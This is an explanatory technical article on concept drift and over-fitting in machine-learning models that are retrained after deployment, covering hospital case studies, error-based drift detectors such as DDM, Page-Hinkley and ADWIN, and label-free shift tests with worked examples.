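# Concept drift and over-fitting to recent data in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

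## How data change after deployment and how models keep learning

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a predictive model's input and the correct output. It is one of the main reasons a model that did well at release does worse a few years later. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, but the retrained model may over-fit to recent data by learning accidental patterns from the last few weeks that do not hold afterwards. Anyone who keeps a model in use for long has to deal with both problems, whether the model forecasts demand for hospital beds or answers questions in a chat window.

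CHARTwatch, a warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, illustrates how such trouble arises. Every hour it collects the laboratory results and vital signs of patients on the general medicine ward, estimates each patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care, and pages the doctors about those at high risk. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes its first years. The team trained the model on admissions from 2011 to 2019 and began a silent trial in November 2019, in which nobody on the ward acted on its output. The ward's patients changed when COVID-19 reached Toronto, because the ward took in most of the hospital's COVID patients outside intensive care and other patients moved elsewhere in the hospital.

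During the silent trial, the hospital also switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The team had to rescale the new values before they reached the model, because otherwise the model would have processed them as if they came from the old test.

Retraining could also have done damage. Doctors treat the patients whom CHARTwatch flags, and some who would have died recover. The hospital's records then show alarming signs followed by a good outcome, and a model retrained on them could learn to associate those signs with low risk. Pou-Prom and colleagues warn of this but report no case of it at St. Michael's. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) reproduced this kind of feedback loop in simulated intensive care units.

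### What can change

Write X for a model's inputs, Y for the correct answer (the label) and t for time. The joint distribution P_t(X,Y) gives how often each combination of inputs and answer turns up at time t. It factors in two ways:

P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X) · P_t(Y|X) = P_t(Y) · P_t(X|Y)

P_t(X) is the mix of cases that arrive, and P_t(Y) is how often each answer occurs overall. P_t(Y|X) is the chance of each answer for a given case, and P_t(X|Y) is the mix of cases that share a given answer. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of X and Y in the training data and the one the model now faces.

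In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a bank launches a phone app and younger people start to apply for loans. Applicants with a given age, income and debt repay as often as before, but the model now has to score many applicants of a kind that was rare in its training data, and its estimates for them were never good.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a larger share of a clinic's patients have influenza in January than in October, but influenza looks the same in both months.

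Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now calls for a different answer. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a new clinical guideline that changes a patient's diagnosis even though the test results are the same. Another example comes from *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), which tests models that predict a pupil's sex from American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Long hair is strong evidence that a pupil is a girl in 1955, but much weaker evidence in 1975.

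The definitions of label shift and concept drift overlap. Suppose a blood value is high in 80% of patients with sepsis and in 10% of other patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the value is high in 80 of them and in 90 of the other 900, so 47% of patients with a high value have sepsis. If the number with sepsis doubles to 200, the value is high in 160 patients with sepsis and 80 without, and the share rises to 67%. Only the frequency of sepsis changed, but this also changed P(Y|X), the probability of sepsis given the blood value. This label shift is therefore also concept drift if concept drift is defined only as a change in P(Y|X). The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different fixes. After a pure label shift, the model still ranks patients in the right order and can be corrected by adjusting for the new frequency, but when the relationship between the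 signs and the disease changes, the model has to learn the new relationship. In real data, the different kinds of shift mostly occur together, as Holzinger and Colletti point out.

Data corruption differs from all of these. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an upstream fault that alters the recorded inputs but not the relation the model should learn. For example, CHARTwatch's training data included a body temperature of 6,932 °C. A model should not adapt to such an error, and the Toronto team clipped extreme values instead. But corruption is hard to identify from a rising error rate, which looks much the same whether the world has changed or a data feed has broken.

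The troponin switch does not fit neatly into the categories. Nobody had made a mistake, but the recorded number now meant something different even though the patients' hearts had not changed, and the right repair was at the input. Not every such switch matters. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined records from seven Toronto hospitals, two of which had upgraded their troponin test in 2015. Its monitoring detected no shift from the upgrade, but it did detect one when another hospital changed how many D-dimer tests (a blood test for clots) it carried out.

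### How fast it changes

Abrupt drift replaces the old relation all at once, as when every doctor in a hospital starts following a new guideline on the first of March. If the doctors adopt it one by one, the drift is gradual, and for some months some follow the old rule and some the new one, in changing proportions. In incremental drift, the relation itself changes in small steps. For example, inflation makes a given salary buy a little less each year, so a loan applicant who earns it becomes a slightly worse risk. Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as with seasonal patterns.

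Inputs can also change abruptly. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. For its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136 because of an administrative decision to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Within the original group the figure was still only 22, so there was little sign that the model had got worse for those patients.

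How useful old data are depends on how quickly the change happens and whether it lasts or recurs. After an abrupt and lasting change, a model trained on older records learns the wrong relation between inputs and outputs. If the change recurs, last winter's records may be the best guide to this winter, and a model that no longer has them must learn the winter pattern again. The choice between short and long training windows is therefore a trade-off between excluding outdated records and keeping those that may become useful again.

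### Locked models and models that keep learning

A locked model keeps the same parameters for as long as it is in use, which has the advantage that the deployed model is exactly the one that was tested. Davis and colleagues noted in 2022 that healthcare still relied mostly on locked models, and that a hospital that licenses one may have no right to retrain it. A later review, *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), suggests that many models in clinical use have no strategy for updates.

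The simplest routine for models that keep learning is to retrain them on a schedule, such as every quarter. This needs no monitoring, but models may be retrained when nothing has changed and not retrained when something has. The alternative is to retrain when a drift detector, a procedure that monitors the data or the errors, finds a change. Subasri and colleagues compared the two on past hospital data, using a model that predicted death within two weeks. Updates triggered by a detected shift did better than updates at fixed intervals and, during the pandemic, better than a locked model. The reported gain over the locked model was 0.44 in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). That gain is too large to accept as reported, because even if the updated model had been perfect, the locked one would have scored only 0.56. The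 result is therefore better evidence that updating helped than of how much it helped.

In online learning, the model adjusts its parameters after every case or small batch. This is the fastest way to respond to changes in the data, but the model also learns from unusual batches before anyone has checked them.

With any of these routines, engineers can either fit a new model from scratch on a chosen training window or continue from the current parameters and train only on new data. Both approaches can lead to over-fitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training examples along with the pattern it was meant to find. For example, if a hospital retrains its model on one month when several very ill patients happened to come from the same nursing home, the model may treat the nursing home's address as a danger sign.

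Continuing from the current parameters also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new cases overwrites parameters that a neural network's earlier abilities depended on. Guan and colleagues worry most about rare diseases and small groups of patients, because a few months of recent data may contain too few examples to maintain those abilities. Subasri and colleagues saw both over-fitting and forgetting when they used longer training periods for their updates.

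### Scoring a model that changes

Checking whether a model is getting worse requires the correct answers, or labels, which often arrive late. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score for the risk that a patient will enter hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied scores from each December, which nobody could check before March. The time between a prediction and its label is called the label delay, usually written τ. At time t an operator can measure accuracy only on cases up to t − τ. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore designed their framework so that anything that depends on labels lags by τ, while checks on the inputs alone use current data.

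A model that learns all the time also has no fixed test set. The standard answer is test-then-train scoring, also called prequential evaluation. When case t arrives, the model makes its prediction ŷ_t. Once the correct answer y_t is known, the evaluator records the loss f(ŷ_t, y_t), for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and only then may the model learn from the case. Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, give the running total as

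prequential error = Σ f(ŷ_t, y_t), summed over t = 1, …, n

Each case thus tests the model before the model trains on it. Dividing the total by n gives an average over the whole history, which can hide a collapse. A model that gets 90% of its first 900 cases right and 50% of the next 100 still averages 86%. Evaluators therefore often use a sliding window or give old cases less weight. Even then, the score covers only the kinds of case that keep arriving. If a model has forgotten how to recognize a rare disease, test-then-train scoring will not show this until a patient with the disease arrives.

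### How much accuracy locked models lose

The best-known figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. Quality decayed in 91% of the 128 pairs. To simulate each deployment, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, then divided its error a random number of days (dT) later by its error at the start.

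The figure counts pairs in which some decay appeared, with no stated cut-off for decay, so it does not show how large the decay typically was. The models were fairly small and all predicted numbers such as temperatures or delays. Vela and colleagues also left out data with abrupt changes, which would probably have made the decay worse. Their most useful finding may be how much the choice of model mattered. On the same dataset, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years while a neural network began to degrade after one year.

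Their conclusion that this ageing is separate from drift goes too far. A locked model is a fixed function, so apart from chance variation, its average error can change only if P_t(X,Y) changes. The experiments do support the claim that drift visible in a plot of the data is a poor guide to which models will fail.

More recent studies measure how much performance declines, and in hospitals, models' ability to rank patients by risk often declines only modestly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) tested models on Hong Kong patients from 2018. A model built on 2008 data reached an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.878 for one built on 2017 data, and the model built on 2013 data did best. CHARTwatch's AUROC fell from 0.786 in its silent test to 0.759 over 19 months of live use that included the pandemic, though its AUROC for the next 48 hours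 rose. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports that another live hospital warning model was still stable eight months after its planned evaluation ended.

However, a model can still rank cases well after its probabilities have become inaccurate. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. The locked version averaged an AUROC of 0.875, close to the 0.89 of versions retrained every three or six months. But the hospital would use such a model to forecast how many beds it needs, and the locked version's forecasts were off by 7.4 beds a day, compared with 4.0 to 4.5 for the retrained versions. AUROC depends only on how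 the model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the estimated risks have all become too high or too low.

The veterans' score followed a similar pattern. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who went on to enter hospital or die fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, and Kolla and colleagues put the extra false alarms at about 18,000. Over the same years, the rate among all veterans fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so in both years a flagged veteran was a little under five times as likely as the average veteran to have a bad outcome. The model picked out high-risk people about as well as before, and the lower rate of bad outcomes would by itself explain most of the loss in precision. The decline was also not steady, as Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018.

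Outside medicine, performance can fall much more steeply. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums dropped from an AUROC of about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks. This is worse than chance, so some of the signals it relied on had probably reversed. The rate of decline also depends on the type of model. Holzinger and Colletti compared many neural networks on portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts, and the networks that were most accurate on data from their training period lost accuracy fastest. Large pretrained networks with frozen parameters, where only a small final layer was trained on the task, were less accurate at first but declined more slowly.

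Retraining usually helps, but it does not always stop the decline. In the fraud data of *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a locked model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6% to 10% higher but also declined. At the Australian hospital, the bed error of the retrained models also grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues retrained on all the data collected so far, and they suspect the older data masked the recent change.

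## Detecting drift from a model's errors

To retrain a model at the right time, an operator has to notice that it is getting worse. If labels arrive soon after the predictions, the model's errors are the most direct evidence. Test-then-train scoring records each mistake as a one and each correct answer as a zero, and an error-based drift detector looks for a rise in the proportion of ones. But error rates also vary by chance. A model that is wrong 10% of the time will usually make between 4 and 16 mistakes in any 100 cases, so 15 mistakes in the last 100 are weak evidence of a change.

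### DDM

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, comes from *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), by Gama, Medas and colleagues. Its premise is that a learner's error rate falls or levels off as long as the source of the data stays the same, so a significant rise means that the source has changed. After case i, DDM computes the running error rate p_i, which is the share of mistakes among all cases so far, and its standard error:

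s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i) / i)

It also stores p_min and s_min, the values at the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. Each new case then brings a comparison with two thresholds:

warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min

alarm: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

When the error rate reaches the warning level, the system starts storing new cases. If the rate drops again, DDM treats the warning as false. If the rate climbs to the alarm level, the system trains a new model on only the cases stored since the warning.

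Suppose a model gets 10% of its first 1,000 cases wrong, with the mistakes evenly spread. Then p_min is 0.1 and s_min is √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.0095, which puts the warning level at 0.1190 and the alarm level at 0.1285. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the running error rate after k more cases is (100 + 0.2k)/(1,000 + k). DDM reaches the warning level at k = 106 and the alarm level at k = 239, when p_i is 0.1193 and s_i is 0.0092. The true error rate has doubled, but the running rate has risen only from 10% to 11.9% because it still includes the 1,000 older cases. The replacement model would start with only the 134 cases from the warning through the alarm, so few that over-fitting is likely.

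A longer stable period before the drift lengthens the delay. After 10,000 cases at 10% error, the same jump takes 641 cases to set off the alarm. The alarm level is closer to 10% because s_min has shrunk, but the additional old cases dilute the new errors more. The Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM), a successor to DDM, discards old cases from its statistics for this reason.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams, and it helped a great deal on most of them. In one with abrupt changes, a neural network's final error fell from 35.1% to 0.2%. In the only stream with gradual drift, the same kind of network's error fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, although a decision tree's error almost halved. They also used DDM to choose a training window from two and a half years of Australian electricity prices. It kept the latest 3,836 records, and an exhaustive search found no better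 window. A model trained on those records had an error of 10.4% on the following day, compared with 18.7% for a model trained on everything.

### Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page-Hinkley test goes back to a quality-control method that E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up how far each error lies above the average so far. With x_i as the error on case i, x̄_i as the mean error up to that case and a as a small allowance, the sum is

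m_t = Σ (x_i − x̄_i − a), summed over i = 1, …, t

and the alarm comes when

m_t − min(m_1, …, m_t) > λ

While the error rate is stable, the allowance slowly lowers the sum, and the minimum falls with it. When errors become more frequent, the sum rises above its minimum, and the test signals an alarm once the gap exceeds λ. It then restarts from zero. The test stores only a few numbers and no past cases, so the operator has to decide separately which data to retrain on.

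ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, does choose a window. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It stores recent errors in a window W, in compressed form, and repeatedly tries splitting the window into an older part with n_0 cases and a newer part with n_1. If the mean errors of the two parts, μ_0 and μ_1, differ by more than a statistical bound, ADWIN drops the older part:

|μ_0 − μ_1| > √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) ), where 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1

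The parameter δ sets the tolerance for false alarms, and a smaller δ means that a larger difference in error rate is needed to raise an alarm. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks when it changes. The cases left in the window after an alarm are the recent ones on which to train a new model.

A long period without drift affects the three methods very differently. The table gives the number of cases before each method raises the alarm, calculated from the formulas for the earlier example, in which the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% and the mistakes are evenly spread.

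| Detector | After 1,000 quiet cases | After 10,000 quiet cases |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 239 | 641 |
| Page-Hinkley (a = 0.005, λ = 20) | 237 | 213 |
| ADWIN (δ = 0.002) | about 4,200 | about 920 |

With a longer history, DDM detects drift more slowly, Page-Hinkley hardly changes, and ADWIN detects drift faster because it has a more precise estimate of the old error rate. The rows don't rank the methods, because the settings allow different numbers of false alarms. The ADWIN formula is also conservative, since it has to hold for any errors between 0 and 1. Software versions usually use a tighter bound that accounts for the variance of the errors, so they react sooner.

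Many other detectors are variations on these ideas. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) counts the cases between consecutive mistakes, a number that should shrink as a model gets worse. EWMA gives recent errors more weight, and STEPD tests whether accuracy in a short recent window differs from accuracy before it.

### False alarms and delay

Every detector has a setting that trades false alarms against delay. If λ in the Page-Hinkley example rises from 20 to 50, chance runs of mistakes will set off the detector much less often, but it will take about 710 cases instead of 237 to signal the real change. The usable range can be narrow. In the calibration runs of *When to Retrain* (2026), a comparison of retraining policies, ADWIN gave no false alarms before the drift with δ at 0.002, but at 0.001 it sometimes missed an abrupt drift.

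Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured false alarms and missed changes on artificial 20,000-case streams, most of which changed halfway through. With default settings, EDDM gave false alarms in every run and DDM in 65% of runs, compared with 18% for ADWIN and 13% for Page-Hinkley. But ADWIN missed 60% of the changes on a stream where the drift was mild enough that a model left alone still got 87% of cases right. Oda then tried to tune each detector to give no false alarms on unchanging data. No setting achieved this for DDM or EDDM, and Page-Hinkley achieved it only with a threshold so high that it missed all the mild drifts.

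DDM raises false alarms partly because it uses the lowest value so far as its baseline. If the model makes unusually few mistakes early on, later results will look worse even though its true error rate hasn't changed. For example, a model with a true error rate of 10% has about a one in 24 chance of making no mistakes in its first 30 cases. If that happens, p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next mistake triggers an alarm. DDM also applies its three-standard-error limit to every new case, so over thousands of cases there are many chances to cross the limit by luck alone.

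Gradual drift is the hardest to detect because the errors never clearly jump. Suppose the error rate in the DDM example climbs steadily from 10% to 20% over 2,000 cases. The alarm then comes after about 1,420 cases instead of 239, and by then the error rate is already 17%. For about the first 90 cases of the drift, p_i + s_i keeps reaching new lows, so the start of the rise becomes part of the baseline. A more sensitive setting would catch the rise earlier but would also react to more chance fluctuations.

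An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of the errors. Oda included a stream with pure covariate shift, in which the model received more cases of a kind it handled badly, and the error-based detectors raised alarms on it. Retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda's own detector avoids this problem by comparing the relation between inputs and labels in an older and a newer window. It made no mistakes in 40 runs, but the streams were chosen to test whether it could tell covariate shift from a change in that relation. It needed 500 to 1,650 cases to respond.

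### How the detectors compare

Of the recent comparisons, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) covers the most methods. Khan and Sadaoui ran 15 methods on eight data streams. Six were artificial, with 40,000 cases and three drifts each, and two were real records of electricity prices and network traffic. They paired each method with two simple learners, naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as cases arrive). The learner retrained after each detected drift, and they used its AUROC as the score.

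With Hoeffding trees on the streams with abrupt drift, FTDD averaged 0.69, the highest of the 11 detectors that monitor a single model. It uses Fisher's exact test to compare the errors in a recent window with those in an older one. The other detectors scored between 0.58 and 0.63. On streams with gradual drift, all 11 scored between 0.58 and 0.60. Methods that maintain several models and reweight or replace them did far better. The adaptive random forest averaged 0.94 on both kinds of artificial stream, but only 0.73 on the real ones, where another ensemble, AUE, reached 0.88.

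These results are better evidence for keeping several models than for any particular detector. Khan and Sadaoui scored the classifier's predictions and did not count alarms, so a detector that fired at the wrong time could still score well. Several single-model scores were close to chance, perhaps partly because the models were retrained on windows of only 50 cases. The figures for the real streams also look unreliable, because the window-based detectors have exactly the same scores as the other single-model detectors, including one outlier. DDM and Page-Hinkley were not among the 15 methods, and all detectors ran with default settings.

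In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) counted the alarms that 14 detectors raised. They shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, introduced a change at a random point and ran each detector 50 times on each combination of dataset and type of drift. The change closest to pure concept drift relabelled all cases of one class as another. When this happened abruptly, even the two best detectors, SEED and STEPD, were far from dependable, with F1 scores of 0.37 and 0.33. ADWIN scored 0.16, and DDM and Page-Hinkley scored 0.09 each.

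Under gradual relabelling, DDM detected 78% of the drifts, but only 6% of its alarms were correct. SEED detected 59%, with 23% of its alarms correct. Gradual drift was harder to detect overall, even though an alarm counted as correct at any point during the transition or for a set time after it. Drift is probably even harder to detect in real streams, because shuffling also removed the daily and seasonal cycles that could set off false alarms.

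The detectors' settings made a considerable difference. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, and most had a higher median F1 score than with their default settings. STEPD owed much of its high ranking to this tuning, while SEED gained nothing from it. Page-Hinkley did badly with both tuned and default settings, and they concluded that it probably has fundamental limitations. Their results on the electricity data cast doubt on that conclusion, because Page-Hinkley's F1 score there was 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree but 0.78 with a boosted ensemble of models, close to the best score of 0.82.

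The choice of learner matters so much because a detector's only input is the learner's errors. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) report that, on one stream with gradual drift, DDM's false alarms were on average about 238,000 cases apart when it monitored naive Bayes and about 1,400 apart when it monitored a Hoeffding tree. To remove this effect, they ran ten detectors, all with default settings, on the errors of one simple classifier that stores only a fixed number of recent cases. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts and found them quickly, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley gave fewer false alarms but were slower. For DDM this is nearly the reverse of Oda's result, so a published ranking is a poor basis for choosing a detector. It is more useful to test the candidates on past errors of the model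 they will monitor.

### When the model itself keeps changing

In continual learning, the errors come from a model that changes along with the data. If updates keep pace with a drift, the error rate stays low and the detector has nothing to find. Suppose that in the DDM example the updates hold the live model's error at 12% after the change, when it would otherwise have risen to 20%. DDM's test value, p_i + s_i, then peaks at about 0.121, which triggers a warning but never reaches the alarm level of 0.1285, however long the stream continues. The operator may be content with 12% error, but would not learn that the model now depends on constant updates or that the older training data have become misleading.

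If an update over-fits to an unusual week, the error rate rises when normal cases return, just as it would under drift. If this triggers an alarm and the system responds by retraining on the most recent data again, it may repeat the over-fitting. Resetting the detector after every update avoids mixing errors from different versions of the model, but it discards the baseline. With frequent resets, a slow decline in accuracy may never produce enough evidence for an alarm.

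One way to separate the two is to keep a frozen copy of the model and score it on the same cases as the live one. The copy makes predictions in the background, and nobody acts on them. If e_live and e_frozen are the two error rates over the same period, then

e_live = e_frozen + (e_live − e_frozen)

Apart from chance, the frozen copy, like any locked model, gets better or worse only when the data change. The difference in brackets is the net effect of all updates since the copy was made. If the frozen copy gets worse while the live model holds steady, the data have shifted and the updates are compensating. If the frozen copy holds steady and the live model gets worse, an update has probably done harm. If both get worse, the updates have failed to keep up with a change in the data, which need not be concept drift.

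Because both models handle the same cases, the comparison can be quite sensitive. Only cases that exactly one model gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose that among the last 1,000 cases, the live model alone was wrong on 60 and the frozen copy alone on 20. If the models were equally good, these 80 cases would split about evenly, with a standard error of about 9 (√80) for the difference between the two counts. The actual difference is 40, more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

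*AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) compares a frozen model with a copy that updated at every step, although it used them as baselines for a new updating method and not as a drift detector. The models forecast the load on computers in Alibaba's data centres, and the test data contained artificial drifts. On one of the two datasets, a sudden drift left the frozen model with an average error of 0.129, against 0.018 for the updated copy. Across all four kinds of drift, the updated copy's error stayed between 0.014 and 0.018, while the frozen model's ranged from 0.033 to 0.129. The updated copy's error alone would have given little sign of how much the data had changed.

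Detecting drift from a frozen copy's errors still requires a suitable detector. Miao and colleagues also tried ADWIN and DDM as triggers for updates, but neither raised an alarm, so the model was never updated. They attribute this to the detectors being designed for answers that are either right or wrong, whereas the size of the model's errors is continuous. The test was also short. With 301 steps and their δ = 0.05, the ADWIN formula above requires the two halves of the window to differ by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own rule compared the average of the last 20 errors with the average on held-out data from before deployment. On the other dataset, it fired 42 times in a 301-step test with a sudden drift at the midpoint.

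The operator also has to replace the frozen copy at some point. After a lasting change, its error rate stays high, and a detector that has already raised the alarm can no longer detect further changes. But if the operator replaces the copy every week, each new copy already reflects the latest data, and slow drift again goes undetected. Keeping two copies of different ages reduces this problem but takes more computation, and neither copy's errors can be measured until the labels arrive.

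## Detecting drift before the correct answers are known

A bank that approves a loan today may not know for two years whether the customer will repay it. During that time, error-based detectors such as DDM and ADWIN have no errors to measure. Most adaptive learning methods assume that each label arrives with its input, but *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) points out that this rarely happens in production.

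Some labels never arrive. The bank cannot find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and a hospital may order a confirmatory test only for patients who already look ill. An error rate based on the available labels covers only the cases that someone chose to check. If a fraud model starts to miss a new kind of fraud that nobody investigates, its measured error rate can stay flat. A model's alerts can also change which outcomes end up in the records, as with CHARTwatch.

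Until the correct answers are known, an operator can monitor the model's inputs and outputs. Guan and colleagues suggest tracking the model's confidence and how often it predicts each class. With a neural network, the operator can also monitor the internal representations, the lists of numbers the network computes from each input on the way to a prediction. Bruin (2025), in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, did this for a recommendation model on eight years of Amazon reviews. Simple distances between representations gave a warning an average of 87 days before performance dropped. Measures that compare whole distributions gave fewer false alarms but often reacted late.

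### Comparing old data with new

The usual tool is a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. For a single number, such as a patient's age, the standard choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F_old(z) be the share of old cases with a value of z or less, and F_new(z) the same share among new cases. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

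D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|, over all values z

Suppose 60% of a hospital's earlier patients were 70 or younger, compared with 45% of this month's, and the gap is smaller at every other age. D is then 0.15, which is significant at the 5% level if each sample has at least about 165 patients. But a model with 50 inputs needs 50 such tests, and two or three would show a significant change by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test here must be significant at the 0.1% level. A D of 0.15 is then significant only if each sample has at least about 340 patients.

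Testing each input separately also misses changes in how inputs combine. For example, low blood pressure and a fast pulse may start to occur in the same patients while each remains as common as before.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the inputs at once. It requires a kernel k(a, b), which measures how similar two cases are. A common choice equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become more different. If X and X′ are random old cases, Z and Z′ are random new ones and E denotes an average, then

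MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2·E[k(X, Z)]

If nothing has changed, an old and a new case are on average as similar as two cases from the same period, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is zero. If pairs from the same period have an average similarity of 0.6 but mixed pairs only 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To check whether this could be chance, the operator shuffles the cases between the two groups many times and counts how often MMD² is at least as large.

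With some kernels, MMD can be zero even when the distributions differ. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that this cannot happen with characteristic kernels, which include the popular Gaussian kernel. A more practical problem is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. The test also becomes less sensitive when each case has many features, which is the subject of *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014).

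Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The operator trains it on half of the cases from each period and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, its expected accuracy on 200 held-out cases, split evenly between the periods, is 50%, and it would score 57% or more only about 3% of the time. The cases it most confidently assigns to the new period help show what has changed.

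Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods in *Failing Loudly*, and much of the later work starts from their comparison. They altered images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one class, and recorded how often each method detected the change. The best method overall applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of the model's output probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. The same tests on the raw pixels detected 36% and 72%, and the classifier detected 21% and 67%.

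The best method is convenient because it uses outputs that any deployed classifier already produces. Subasri and colleagues combined model outputs with MMD on 14-day windows to trigger their updates in Toronto. But the method needs a fairly strong shift. Even with 10,000 images, it detected slight noise in only 10% of trials.

### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

Many of the shifts these tests detect are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side and then tested it on photographs taken from the other. The tests detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a statistically significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes look slightly different. With enough data, almost any small difference becomes significant, so significance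 does not measure how much a shift affects the model.

Their remedy was to have someone label the cases that the classifier most confidently identified as new, and to check the model's answers against those labels. They report that this requires labels for between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 of the cases in the sample. It still requires someone who can supply correct answers quickly, which a bank waiting for loans to mature does not have.

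A change in P(Y|X) that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged cannot be detected without labels. Suppose a new guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension. The same kinds of patient keep arriving, so the inputs, internal representations and outputs of a locked model look the same as before. But the model is now wrong about every patient between the old threshold and the new one. A larger sample or a more sensitive test would not help, because the unlabelled data are not affected by the change.

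### Estimating how common a disease has become

An operator can learn much more from unlabelled data by assuming what kind of shift has occurred. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) assume pure label shift and use a model's outputs to estimate how common each class has become.

Take a model that flags 80% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and 10% of those who do not (its false-positive rate). If π is the prevalence, meaning the share of patients with the disease, then

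share flagged = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

At a prevalence of 10%, the model flags 8% + 9% = 17% of patients. If the share then rises to 24%, the new prevalence is

π = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

The prevalence has doubled, and the operator can work this out without any new labels. With more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues solve the same equation in matrix form, using the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class. This matrix must be invertible, which with two classes means only that the model flags sick and healthy patients at different rates.

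The model does not have to be accurate, but the estimate is more sensitive to error when the model separates positive and negative cases poorly. If the model flags 80% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimated prevalence by about 1.4 points. If those rates are 30% and 20%, the same error moves the estimate by 10 points.

The calculation is valid only if P(X|Y) has not changed, so that the model still flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Concept drift can break this assumption. Suppose the model flags patients with a high blood value, and a popular new medicine raises that value in healthy people. The false-positive rate rises to 17.8%, while the prevalence stays at 10%. The model again flags 24% of patients (8% + 16%), so the formula again gives a prevalence of 20%, twice the true figure. An operator who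 trusted this result would raise the risk estimates of flagged patients, even though they are less likely to be sick than flagged patients were before the medicine came into use.

The table compares these two explanations with covariate shift, in which high values become more common but indicate the same risk as before. In the table, the model's only input is whether the blood value is high.

| Situation | Patients flagged | Patients with the disease | Flagged patients with the disease | Model's accuracy |
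|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 17% | 10% | 47% | 89% |
| Label shift | 24% | 20% | 67% | 88% |
| Covariate shift | 24% | 13% | 47% | 85% |
| Concept drift | 24% | 10% | 33% | 82% |

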